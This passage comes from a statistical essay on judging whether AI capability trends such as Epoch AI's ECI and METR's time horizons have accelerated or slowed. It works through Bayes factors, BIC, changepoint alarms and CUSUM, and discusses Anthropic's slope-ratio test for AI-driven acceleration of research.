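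The shape of the tails would matter a great deal for a more extreme score. With the narrower spread, a score of 180 would favour doubling by 28 to 1 under a normal distribution, but by only 2.4 to 1 with heavy tails. Neither hypothesis predicts a score near 180, so with heavy tails the score counts mainly as an outlier.

Measurement error is a bigger concern, because a test measures ability less precisely when scores are near its ceiling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. Other recent records have an error of roughly 2 ECI points. If Claude Fable 5.2's error is instead 4 points, the figure *A benchmark is a sensor* gives for scores near the ceiling, the Bayes factor for doubling drops to between 1.6 and 1.8. That assumption is pessimistic, because the 4-point figure comes from a single test and Epoch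 AI combines several.

### A second high score

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached a similar score about a week later, and Hong lists the two models together at the top of the index. If the two results were independent and each had a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of doubling, their combined Bayes factor would be 9.

The two results are far from independent. About 60% of the variance in the November prediction comes from uncertainty about the line, which affects both models equally, so this alone gives their residuals a correlation of about 0.6. Shared tests and training methods could raise it further. With a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8, the two results together count as 1.1 to 1.25 independent results, and the combined factor is between 3.4 and 3.9.

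The second score still helps rule out the possibility that Claude Fable 5.2 scored well only because the tests happened to suit Claude models. If that were the reason, we wouldn't expect an OpenAI model to match it.

After these corrections, a Bayes factor of about 2 for the two results together seems reasonable. It is this low mainly because the scale may have changed. A forecaster who started with a 10% probability of doubling should end up near 20%. A more precise figure would be misleading, because exact arithmetic doesn't make rough inputs more precise, as Lingenfelter (2026) argues in *When Bayesian Numbers Look Firmer Than They Are*.

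### Adding up results

A forecaster rarely has to stop at one result. Bayes factors from successive results multiply, so their logarithms add:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log Bayes factor 1 + log Bayes factor 2 + …

With logarithms to base 2, adding 1 doubles the odds and subtracting 1 halves them.

Suppose that after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a forecaster gave a 20% probability to the hypothesis that progress had just slowed to 7 points a year. The alternative was that it would continue at 14. The prior odds are 1 to 4, or −2 in base-2 logarithms. The next five records, with a standard deviation of 2 points around either prediction, would have changed the forecast like this:

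| Model | Expected at 14 a year | Expected at 7 a year | Score | Log Bayes factor for a slowdown | Probability of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 152.3 | 151.2 | 150.3 | +0.6 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 152.0 | 153.1 | −0.1 | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.8 | 152.4 | 155.1 | −1.3 | 13% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 157.0 | 153.5 | 156.2 | −1.2 | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.1 | 154.0 | 158.6 | −3.6 | 0.5% |

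The log odds of a slowdown fall from −2 to −7.6, which means odds of about 1 to 190. GPT-5.2 Pro's score was almost exactly what the trend predicted, yet it cut the odds of a slowdown by more than half. GPT-5.3 Codex's score did the same, despite being slightly below the trend's prediction. The later results count for more because the scores predicted by the trend and by a slowdown move further apart over time.

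The forecaster could have chosen 14 points a year without hindsight, because a line through the six records up to GPT-5 already has that slope in Epoch AI's September data. But the final probability of 0.5% is too low, because the calculation treats the five errors as independent. Strictly, each new Bayes factor should use the probability of the new result given all the earlier results.

Judging each model alone also breaks this rule, because it ignores the earlier results. Suppose five models each favour a faster pace by a factor of 1.5, and their errors are independent. Someone who returns to a 10% prior every time would reach 14% after each model and never become concerned. Combining the five results gives a factor of 7.6, which raises the probability from 10% to 46%.

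The same thing happens if a forecaster only checks whether each result is inside the prediction interval. Five results could all be inside it but near the top, and together be strong evidence of acceleration. The edge of the interval has no special importance for the odds. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was just outside and had a Bayes factor of 2.5 for doubling at the wider spread, while a score of 173.8 would have been inside with a factor of 2.4.

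A period without a new record is also evidence. On the September scale, the old trend line doesn't reach 174 until mid-April 2027, while the line with a doubled pace reaches it in late December 2026. If the scale has risen by 3 points, the old line reaches 174 by late January 2027. A lucky model could beat 174 earlier under either hypothesis, but several months without a new record would favour the old pace, and a forecaster should then lower the odds of a doubling.

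## What a bend is and how rival curves are compared

A Bayes factor for one new model compares predictions that a forecaster has already worked out. To tell whether a whole series has changed course, we have to fit rival curves to all of its points and see which curve the points support. A curve with more adjustable parameters almost always fits better, so the comparison has to penalize the extra parameters.

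### Four ways a trend can change

A steady series follows y = a + bt, where a is the starting level, b is the rate of rise and t is time. It can depart from that line in four basic ways:

| Change | Formula | What happens to the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at date T | y = a + bt + J × S, where S is 0 before T and 1 afterwards | Stays at b, after a one-off shift of J points |
| Bend at date T | y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − T) | Changes from b to b + c and stays there |
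| Smooth curvature | y = a + bt + ct² | Changes by 2c every year |
| Levelling off | y = a + L / (1 + e^(−k(t − T))) | Rises until T, then falls toward zero |

A jump and a bend can also happen together, which produces two separate lines with different levels and slopes.

These changes are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose a new model scores 5 points above the old line. If the series has jumped, models a year later will also be about 5 points above the line. If the slope instead rose six months ago, by 10 points per year, those later models will be 15 points above it. If the score was lucky, they will be back on the line.

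*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked whether Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, marked the start of a faster trend. A reader replied with figures from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's earlier models had risen by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead, but Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only 1.0 above it. The reader concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably not sped up Anthropic's research by much. Nine days is a short period to base that conclusion on, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower than Claude Mythos Preview, so its score is weak evidence about the frontier. But the faster trend was no better supported, since the only evidence for it was a single high score.

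A rule that uses only two models can't distinguish a jump from a bend either. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alarm for when a company's best score rises at least five times as fast as a baseline rate, measured over at least three months. Claude Mythos Preview scored 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4. Compared with Claude Opus 4.6, released only 61 days before Mythos Preview, the ratio is 3.3. Either a jump or a bend could produce these ratios, but over a longer period the ratio would fall back toward 1 after a jump and stay high after a bend.

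Anterola and colleagues also insist that the baseline must come from a fixed period. Otherwise each year's faster progress would raise the baseline for the next, and smooth curvature might never trigger the alarm.

### A straight line against a two-piece line

Suppose nine models set successive records on an invented index, half a year apart. The best-fitting straight line rises by 10 points a year, while the best-fitting two-piece line rises by 8 points a year for two years and then by 12 points a year.

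| Year | Score | Straight line | Residual | Two-piece line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 82.2 | +1.8 | 84 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 87 | 87.2 | −0.2 | 88 | −1 |
| 1 | 94 | 92.2 | +1.8 | 92 | +2 |
| 1.5 | 95 | 97.2 | −2.2 | 96 | −1 |
| 2 | 100 | 102.2 | −2.2 | 100 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 107 | 107.2 | −0.2 | 106 | +1 |
| 3 | 110 | 112.2 | −2.2 | 112 | −2 |
| 3.5 | 119 | 117.2 | +1.8 | 118 | +1 |
| 4 | 124 | 122.2 | +1.8 | 124 | 0 |

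The straight line's residuals are mostly positive at the ends and negative in the middle, as they would be if the trend were accelerating. Its squared residuals add up to 27.6, compared with 12.0 for the two-piece line. The smaller sum doesn't by itself show that the trend bent, because a two-piece line with equal slopes is a straight line, so the best two-piece fit can never be worse than the best straight one.

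The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a charge for each parameter:

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of fitted parameters. A lower BIC is better. The straight line has two parameters, a level and a slope, and its BIC is 10.1 + 4.4 = 14.5. The two-piece line has four (a level, two slopes and the date of the bend), and its BIC is 2.6 + 8.8 = 11.4.

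To turn the difference into an approximate Bayes factor, we halve it and raise e to that power. The difference is 3.1, which gives a factor of 4.7 in favour of the bend. If we had known the date of the bend before seeing the scores, instead of having to search for it, the two-piece line would have only three fitted parameters and the factor would be 14, about three times as large.

### Marginal likelihood and its built-in penalty

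BIC approximates a more basic quantity, the marginal likelihood:

P(data | curve) = ∫ P(data | parameters) × P(parameters) d(parameters)

A curve's marginal likelihood is the probability of the scores averaged over every version of the curve, with each version weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. Dividing one curve's marginal likelihood by another's gives an exact Bayes factor. This automatically penalises a flexible curve, because most of its versions predict scores that didn't happen, which lowers the average.

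To calculate it for the invented index, we need to say what sort of bend we expected. Suppose scores scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a bend was equally likely at any of the five middle release dates. Suppose also that the change in slope has a bell-curve prior centred on zero, so that speeding up and slowing down are equally likely. The result then depends on how wide that bell curve is:

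| Standard deviation of the prior on the change in slope | Bayes factor for a bend |
|---|---|
| 4 points a year | 4.7 |
| 20 points a year | 1.7 |
| 100 points a year | 0.3 |

The scores are 32 times as probable under the best two-piece line as under the best straight line, but averaging over all the bends the prior allows removes most of that advantage. With the widest prior, nearly all of those bends are absurdly large, and the comparison favors the straight line. So a forecaster who uses a very wide prior, claiming to have no idea how big a bend might be, makes it very hard for the comparison to favor any realistic bend.

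BIC gives the same answer as the first row, but partly by luck. It roughly corresponds to using a prior with as much information as one data point, and the approximation is reliable only with many more than nine data points.

Another approach, which needs no prior, is to fit both curves to the early scores and see which predicts the later ones better. Fitted to the first seven models' scores, the straight line predicts 114.4 and 118.9 for the last two models. The two-piece line, which now bends at year 1.5, predicts 115.5 and 120.4. The actual scores were 119 and 124, so both curves were too low, with typical errors of 4.9 points for the straight line and 3.6 for the two-piece line. If the extra parameters had only been fitting noise, the two-piece line would probably have done worse. This test is limited because it checks predictions for only two models.

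### An argument about METR's data

These choices came up in a forum dispute about METR's time horizons. An analyst fitted both kinds of line to the logarithms of the record time horizons, and the two-piece line had the lower BIC. The result held when the analyst repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the models.

A commenter objected that anyone can improve a fit by adding a parameter, for example by bending the line to hit the last point exactly. The analyst replied that BIC penalizes added parameters. The commenter thought the size of the penalty was arbitrary and suggested instead choosing starting odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of the straight line, and multiplying them by the ratio of the marginal likelihoods.

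The two sides were closer than they seemed, because BIC approximates the same ratio. The commenter's procedure is still better in principle, because a forecaster has to state how likely a bend was and how large it would probably be, which BIC leaves implicit. Both assumptions affect the result. On the invented index, starting odds of 4 to 1 against a bend and a factor of 4.7 give a 54% probability that the line bent. With the same odds and the factor of 1.7 from the wider prior, the probability is about 30%.

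Another commenter doubted that the date of the bend was reliable and predicted that it would move by several months if the analyst dropped some of the points. The date did move, but by less than that for most samples. Half the estimates were between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty was at the start of 2023 or earlier.

Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, built a Bayesian model of METR's results that allowed for errors in the human task times. It also put the bend in early 2024, with a slope more than seven times as steep afterwards, but the two-piece line received only 64% of the stacking weight, which is a curve's share in the mixture of curves that best predicts left-out data. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win". The evidence for a bend can be weak even when the estimated bend is large, because the estimate may be very uncertain.

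### Epoch AI's contest between eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a much larger comparison based on predicting later data. It used four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from individual questions on several tests, including FrontierMath and practice problems for school competitions
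- an index built in a similar way from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest:

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | One line for non-reasoning models and a separate one for reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | A straight line or a line with one bend, whichever has the lower BIC |
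| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c × ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) |

The hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at the date t₀, so it represents a "singularity". METR's time horizons are already expressed as logarithms in this data, so an exponential curve fitted to them would mean that the horizons grow faster than exponentially, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

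Epoch AI restricted the last five of the eight curves to versions that speed up, and none of the eight levels off. Only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown a slowdown. The study is therefore a good test of whether progress accelerated but a weaker test of whether it slowed.

Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured how well the curve predicted later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the test until the end of the series. The starting windows ended in January 2024 for METR's data, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML V2. Epoch AI measured errors over several forecast periods, from the next model alone to a full year. Its main period was six months, because a shorter one would hardly have tested the forecasts and a longer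 one would have left few models to test them on.

Differences in average error can depend on one or two models. Epoch AI therefore removed each observation in turn (or, for daily series, blocks containing a tenth of the data) and checked whether another curve overtook the winner. Any curve that did so in at least 5% of these trials also counted as one of the best performers. This is a generous standard, because with 20 observations or fewer, a single removal is enough to reach 5%. Epoch AI describes this procedure as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

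Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, the reasoning split did best. It has a jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. But several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

Epoch AI proposed the reasoning split in 2026, when researchers already knew that reasoning models had done well, and the test could not remove that advantage. Predicting held-out scores keeps later data from influencing a curve's parameters, but researchers can still choose the type of curve in hindsight. The windows also overlap, so a model like o3 affects the errors in several of them, and a curve that predicts it well gets credit more than once. I expect both problems to exaggerate the split's lead over the other accelerating curves more than they exaggerate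 the evidence for acceleration, since the straight line lost to several different rivals.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line predicting it best and no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the comparison could easily have missed a real bend.

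The three measures that did accelerate consist largely of mathematics and programming. Companies have targeted both, and a computer can check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Because the three measures mostly cover the same kind of work, their agreement is only limited evidence of a general acceleration.

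### April or September 2024

Epoch AI has published two different dates for the ECI's acceleration. The analyses differ in both their data and the curves they allow:

| | April 2024 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Records used | 17, from December 2021 to November 2025 | 10 non-reasoning and 13 reasoning, from March 2023 to June 2026 |
| Type of curve | One continuous line with a bend | Two separate lines |
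| Choice of date | Best of 5,000 candidate dates | Release of the first reasoning models |
| Slope before | 8 points a year | 6 points a year |
| Slope after | 15 points a year | 14 points a year |

In the earlier analysis, Epoch AI found a BIC of 47.0 for the two-piece line and 50.4 for the straight line, which gives a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the two-piece line. A forecaster who initially favoured the straight line by 4 to 1 would then give the bend a 59% probability. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, the two-piece line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the samples. The 90% intervals were wide, at 6 to 11 points a year before the bend, 13 to 18 points a year after it, and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up.

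The two dates differ mainly because a continuous line can't jump. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, those lines were at 132.6 and 137.3, a gap of 4.7 points. If we extend the steeper line backwards, it meets the other in early February 2024. A continuous line can only cover the gap by steepening earlier, which puts the bend months before the jump.

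A continuous line that bends in April and two separate lines that change over on 12 September fit the same 17 records almost equally well. Their squared errors are about 138 and 133, and both have four fitted parameters, so the Bayes factor is only about 1.4 in favour of the separate lines. If the line stays continuous but the bend moves to September, the error rises to about 159, which makes the scores roughly a third as probable as with a bend in April. The evidence for April is therefore modest and depends on ruling out a jump.

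One good reason to think something changed before September is that non-reasoning models were speeding up too. Their record rose by only 0.3 points in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), then by 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year doesn't show this acceleration. Part of the explanation may be that GPT-4 was unusually good for its time, about 3 points above the fitted line, which would make progress over the following year look slow.

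The choice of starting point also explains why one analysis has a gain of 8 points a year before the change and the other has 6. The earlier analysis includes the rapid gains of 2022, when the record went from around 110 to almost 119 within months. The later one begins with GPT-4, so its first year is the slow one that followed that model. Scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, though. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, scores 104, with an interval from 82 to 110. Epoch AI says that leaving out the early models would not substantially change its conclusions.

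Epoch AI applied the same method to METR's data and found a 40% speed-up starting in October 2024, about six months later than the forum analyst's typical estimate. The acceleration in 2024 is much better established than the month it started, so the month is weak evidence for what caused it.

### When only one measure bends

A different method tests for a break by comparing the fit before and after every possible date. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, used it on a benchmark of how well models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. For each possible date, they fitted one line to all the models and separate lines before and after that date, and calculated:

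F = ((RSS of one line − RSS of two lines) / 2) / (RSS of two lines / (n − 4))

A large F means that splitting the series greatly improves the fit. But when many dates are tested, the largest F will often be high by chance. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore ran the same search on 3,000 artificial series with no break to see how high the largest F gets.

They applied the test to two measures from the same runs. The first was how much less computing power a model needs than a human expert to reach the same score. This doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Its largest F was 26.5, and fewer than one in a thousand of the artificial series reached that level. The second was the quality of the model's final result, regardless of how much computing power it used. This doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Its largest F was 7.2, and 12% of the artificial series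 had a largest F at least that high.

Whether AI progress on these tasks accelerated depends on whether we care about speed or the final result. The second measure provides little evidence of a bend, though it doesn't rule out a smaller one, since its largest F was on the same date as the first measure's. A forecaster who looked at both measures but reported only the one that bent would mislead readers.

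To allow for uncertainty about the date of the bend, Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and chose the date afresh each time. The chosen date was 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 was released, in 48% of the samples and usually the date of a nearby release in the rest. The 95% interval for the new doubling time was 1.7 to 5.0 months, compared with 2.3 to 4.8 months if they fixed the date. Replacing the two separate lines with a continuous one changed the doubling time only from about 2.7 months to 2.5, so it hardly matters here, unlike in the ECI, whether the series jumped.

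### What a convincing slowdown would look like

The same standards apply to a downward bend. Suppose the frontier on the ECI slowed from 14 points a year to 7. A two-piece line with the flatter second slope should then have a BIC at least 3 points below the straight line's, as it did for the upward bend of 2024. Six months after the bend, the two lines' predictions would be 3.5 ECI points apart, and the flatter line's should also be closer to the scores of several new models in a row.

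The result should hold when any single model is removed, especially the latest one. It should also appear on more than one measure, including tests where the best models still score well below the ceiling. A slowdown only in mathematics and programming would be as limited a finding as the acceleration was.

A one-off drop in level is the hardest alternative to exclude. If companies start holding models back for an extra three months, the public frontier falls 3.5 points behind its old line and then continues at 14 points a year. Anterola and colleagues point out that a company might delay a release to avoid setting off their alarm. To tell a delay from a bend, we have to wait to see whether the gap keeps growing.

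The 13 reasoning-model records up to June 2026 show no downward bend. The best-fitting two-piece line bends slightly upward in autumn 2025, but BIC, which penalises its two extra parameters, favours the straight line by about 1.4 to 1.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that a slowdown is coming. It models METR's time horizons as the sum of two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. The base-model curve passes its steepest point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve should do so soon, after which the time horizon would level off.

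This hypothesis is reasonable, since a new method may well bring large gains that eventually run out. But the paper measures fit by the error on the same models used to fit the curves, which doesn't penalize a curve for being flexible. There were also no data for the period covered by the S-curve's distinctive prediction. Contrary to that prediction, the ECI record rose from 156.2 in February 2026 to 162.5 in June, after the paper appeared, a rate of about 18 points a year.

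## How soon a bend can be detected, and how often the alarm is false

A forecaster who waits several years can usually tell whether a trend has bent, but by then the answer is of little use. Judging sooner means relying on fewer results, and a single model that scores well by luck looks much like a change of pace. An alarm for bends therefore has to be judged both on how long it takes to go off after a real change and on how often it goes off when nothing has changed. Making the alarm more sensitive shortens the delay but produces more false alarms.

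Frequent checking alone produces false alarms. The ECI frontier has gained about seven records a year since reasoning models appeared. If a forecaster tests each new record with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 30%.

### An alarm tested on invented data

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Epoch AI and co-authors at Google DeepMind, measured how soon a bend can be detected and how often the alarm is false, using simulated data where the true trend was known. A typical simulation spread 600 models over ten years. Their capability rose along a straight line, with random noise, until a chosen date and then rose at a multiple of the old pace. Thirty benchmarks got harder at a steady rate. Each model took a random quarter of them, and the researchers dropped scores below 5% or above 95%.

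They then ignored the true capabilities and estimated them from the scores. They fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, placed the bend at the date that fit best, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. If the ratio passed a threshold, the alarm went off.

With moderate noise, the alarm detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it eightfold, from half to four times the baseline level, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

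A simple calculation gives almost the same number. If results arrive at a steady rate, the error in a slope measured over a period T is proportional to the noise divided by T^1.5. To keep the error the same with eight times the noise, T has to be 8^(2/3) = 4 times as long. By the same calculation, a larger acceleration should be much quicker to detect, but in the simulations the size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

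Detecting a bend in the real frontier would probably take longer than two to three months. The simulations had 40 to 120 models a year, all following the frontier trend apart from noise, so they would produce records more often than companies do. The real ECI usually gains only one or two records in two or three months.

False alarms are the bigger problem. When Epoch AI ran the procedure on data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. This isn't surprising, because a slope fitted to a few recent models is very uncertain and the procedure searches for the date that makes the bend fit best. Epoch AI recommends using the alarm only to decide what to investigate further.

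On the real scores, the same procedure put the bend in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 was just under the threshold of 2, so the alarm did not go off, although later analyses support the change fairly well. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7. Like the edge of a prediction interval, the threshold has no special importance, and a ratio of 1.95 is nearly as strong evidence of a bend as 2.05.

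### What a flag is worth

Suppose a forecaster gives an acceleration a prior probability of 10% and assumes that the alarm detects 90% of real accelerations. At the average false positive rate of 38%, only about one alarm in five is correct.

| False positive rate | Probability of acceleration after a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 54% | 16% | 2.4% |

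If less noisy scores cut the false positive rate from 38% to 14%, a flagged acceleration would be twice as likely to be real, but it would still be more likely to be a false alarm.

A second alarm helps if it is independent of the first. Two independent alarms, each with a false positive rate of 38%, would raise the probability of a bend from 10% to 38%. But a second alarm from the same series a month later uses mostly the same scores, so a model whose lucky scores set off the first alarm will probably set off the second. If 80% of false alarms and 95% of correct ones repeat, the second alarm raises the probability only from 21% to 24%. An alarm from a series with different tests is stronger evidence, provided the forecaster also counts the series that raised no alarm, because with three independent alarms, each with a false positive rate of 14%, at least one goes off falsely 36% of the time.

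Silence from such an alarm is more informative than a flag. At the average false positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds of an acceleration by 2.4, while silence divides them by about 6. Silence is this informative only once enough time has passed for the alarm to detect an acceleration. If the alarm catches half of recent accelerations, silence lowers the probability of one only from 10% to about 8%.

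### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic uses a similar test in its safety assessments. One warning sign in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when its models need stronger safeguards, is that automated AI research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic began tracking this pace in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, using its own version of the ECI, the AECI. The AECI uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

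The test keeps only the Anthropic models that advanced the company's frontier and fits a line with one bend. The later slope is 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of the three model releases before Claude Mythos Preview is used as the bend.

The range is wide because the later slope depends on very little data. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.6, the faster stretch lasts only 61 days and ends at a single model, so a one-point error in that model's score changes the slope by about six points a year. Anthropic acknowledges that the error bars are large, partly because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model well.

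Anthropic also sensibly checked for false alarms by refitting the index at each earlier release, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. The check can't establish a low false positive rate, though, because the frontier line had only eight models before Claude Mythos Preview. Even if none of the eight had set off a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 30%.

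Anthropic treats the test as a way of ruling acceleration out, for much the same reason that silence is worth more than a flag. If general progress hasn't sped up, AI probably hasn't sped it up. If progress has sped up, someone still has to find out why. The company concluded that its trajectory had bent upward but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace:

- Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they had made the advances without significant help from AI. This is the most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check it because the details are confidential.
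- The slope up to Claude Mythos Preview reflects the help of earlier models, not of Mythos Preview itself. That is a good reason not to blame the new model, but it doesn't rule out that earlier models sped up the work.
- Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power to test ideas. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it this way would take roughly ten times the productivity gain.
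- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution shrank when Anthropic looked into them. It followed up only positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody reported.

These reasons concern the cause of the bend. Whether there was a lasting bend at all depended on the models that came next.

### What a weaker model can show

The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about 1 point above Anthropic's older trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. It couldn't change the slope ratio, which is calculated only from models that advance the frontier.

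Claude Opus 4.7 can still help test a more specific claim, that all of Anthropic's models had started improving faster. Placing the bend at Claude Opus 4.5 raises the slope from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If the Opus models had also improved at that faster pace, Claude Opus 4.7 should have been about 5.2 points above the old line. With a standard deviation of 2 points, its actual score favours the old pace by about 8 to 1.

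But if the speed-up came from something only the Mythos models had, such as greater size, Claude Opus 4.7 should have scored near the old line anyway. Its score then isn't evidence for either explanation, and it can't show whether the next Mythos model will continue the faster trend or return to the old one. A forecaster therefore has to decide which kinds of model a speed-up should affect before counting a weaker model's score as evidence against it.

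### The measure in later system cards

Claude Opus 4.8 also left the slope ratio unchanged because it didn't advance the frontier. Anthropic gave it an AECI of 155.5, between Claude Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Claude Mythos Preview at 158.3. These figures come from only 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches.

Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, was a better test because it did advance the frontier. Anthropic estimated its score at 161.3 (95% interval 157.3 to 165.4) and that of the best version of Claude Mythos Preview at 158.9. Both were about the same distance above the old trend line. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the line up once and the old slope had then resumed, and that this was inconsistent with gains that compound from one model to the next.

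The numbers fit that reading, but they are weaker evidence for it than Anthropic suggests. The gain was 2.4 points in 63 days. Over that time, the old pace of 13.6 points a year would give a gain of 2.3 points, a pace of 28.8 would give 5.0, and the steepest slope Anthropic had fitted, 67.4 points a year, would give 11.6. If we treat the errors in the two scores as independent, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The result then favours the old pace over the steepest slope by about 400 to 1, or about 40 to 1 if each model also scatters around its line by 1.5 points. It favours the old pace over a pace of 28.8 by only 1.6 to 1. Comparing Claude Mythos 5 with the best of several Mythos Preview versions also makes the gain look slightly smaller.

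Anthropic's view had some outside support. METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Anthropic quotes METR's finding that the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. But METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities with those tasks or rule out a larger gain.

In July, the result for Claude Opus 5 weakened the idea that only the Mythos models had gained. Anthropic estimated its AECI at 162.1, statistically indistinguishable from that of Claude Mythos 5. It was the first Opus model above the old trend, by a similar amount to the Mythos models. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive" and didn't interpret the result as a further change of slope. Claude Opus 4.7's position in April had poorly predicted where the Opus models would be three months later.

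By September the baseline had changed as well. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that month's system card, describes the new model's AECI as "right on its Mythos-era trend". A model can be on that trend and still be far above the pre-April trend. This matters because repeated jumps can amount to a bend. If Anthropic's models jumped five points once a year and rose at the old pace in between, the long-run slope would be five points a year steeper, yet each jump could pass as a one-off. Claude Fable 5.2's high score on Epoch AI's public index in November raised the question again.

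Outsiders can't easily settle the question with Anthropic's data. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* notes that the company shares the AECI results only as a plot, so the paper uses values read off the chart.

### Methods for results that arrive one at a time

Epoch AI describes its own alarm as ad hoc and suggests that methods from sequential testing, the branch of statistics that deals with data as they come in, could be more reliable. The best-known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for monitoring factory production. It adds up the evidence for a change but never lets the total fall below zero:

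new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + log Bayes factor of the latest result)

The alarm goes off when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose an index gains 4 points a quarter on average, and we want to know if the pace has doubled to 8. The gains vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each quarter then adds (8 − 4) / 2² × (gain − 6), which equals the gain minus 6, to the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor for a doubling. A gain of 7 adds 1, and a gain of 4 subtracts 2.

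| Quarter | Gain | Gain minus 6 | CUSUM total | Probability that the pace has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 | 3% |
| 2 | 3 | −3 | 0 | 4% |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 0 | 6% |
| 4 | 7 | +1 | 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 9 | +3 | 4 | 56% |
| 6 | 8 | +2 | 6 | 88% |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm goes off in the fifth quarter. It goes off this early because the total can't fall below zero. Without that floor, the total would have been −6 after three quarters, and the three fast quarters would only have brought it back to zero. Early ordinary results are evidence that the pace hadn't changed yet, and they shouldn't count against a later change.

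The choice of threshold sets the trade between speed and false alarms. These averages come from a standard approximation:

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 quarters | 1.7 quarters |
| 3 | 100 quarters | 2.2 quarters |
| 4 | 280 quarters | 2.7 quarters |

Each extra point on the threshold makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays detection by only half a quarter. This trade-off is very favorable, but it depends on low noise. If the standard deviation of the gains were 4 points instead of 2, it would take about six quarters to detect a doubling while keeping false alarms to one in 100 quarters.

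Real scores also break the assumption that gains are independent. A lucky score makes one gain too large and the next too small, so it is better to compare each score with a forecast based on all the earlier ones.

The last column of the first table comes from Bayesian online changepoint detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay introduced in 2007. CUSUM looks for a change of a particular size and gives only an alarm. Adams and MacKay's method estimates how long ago the last change happened, and it keeps a probability for every possible answer. In a simplified form, each new result leads to three steps:

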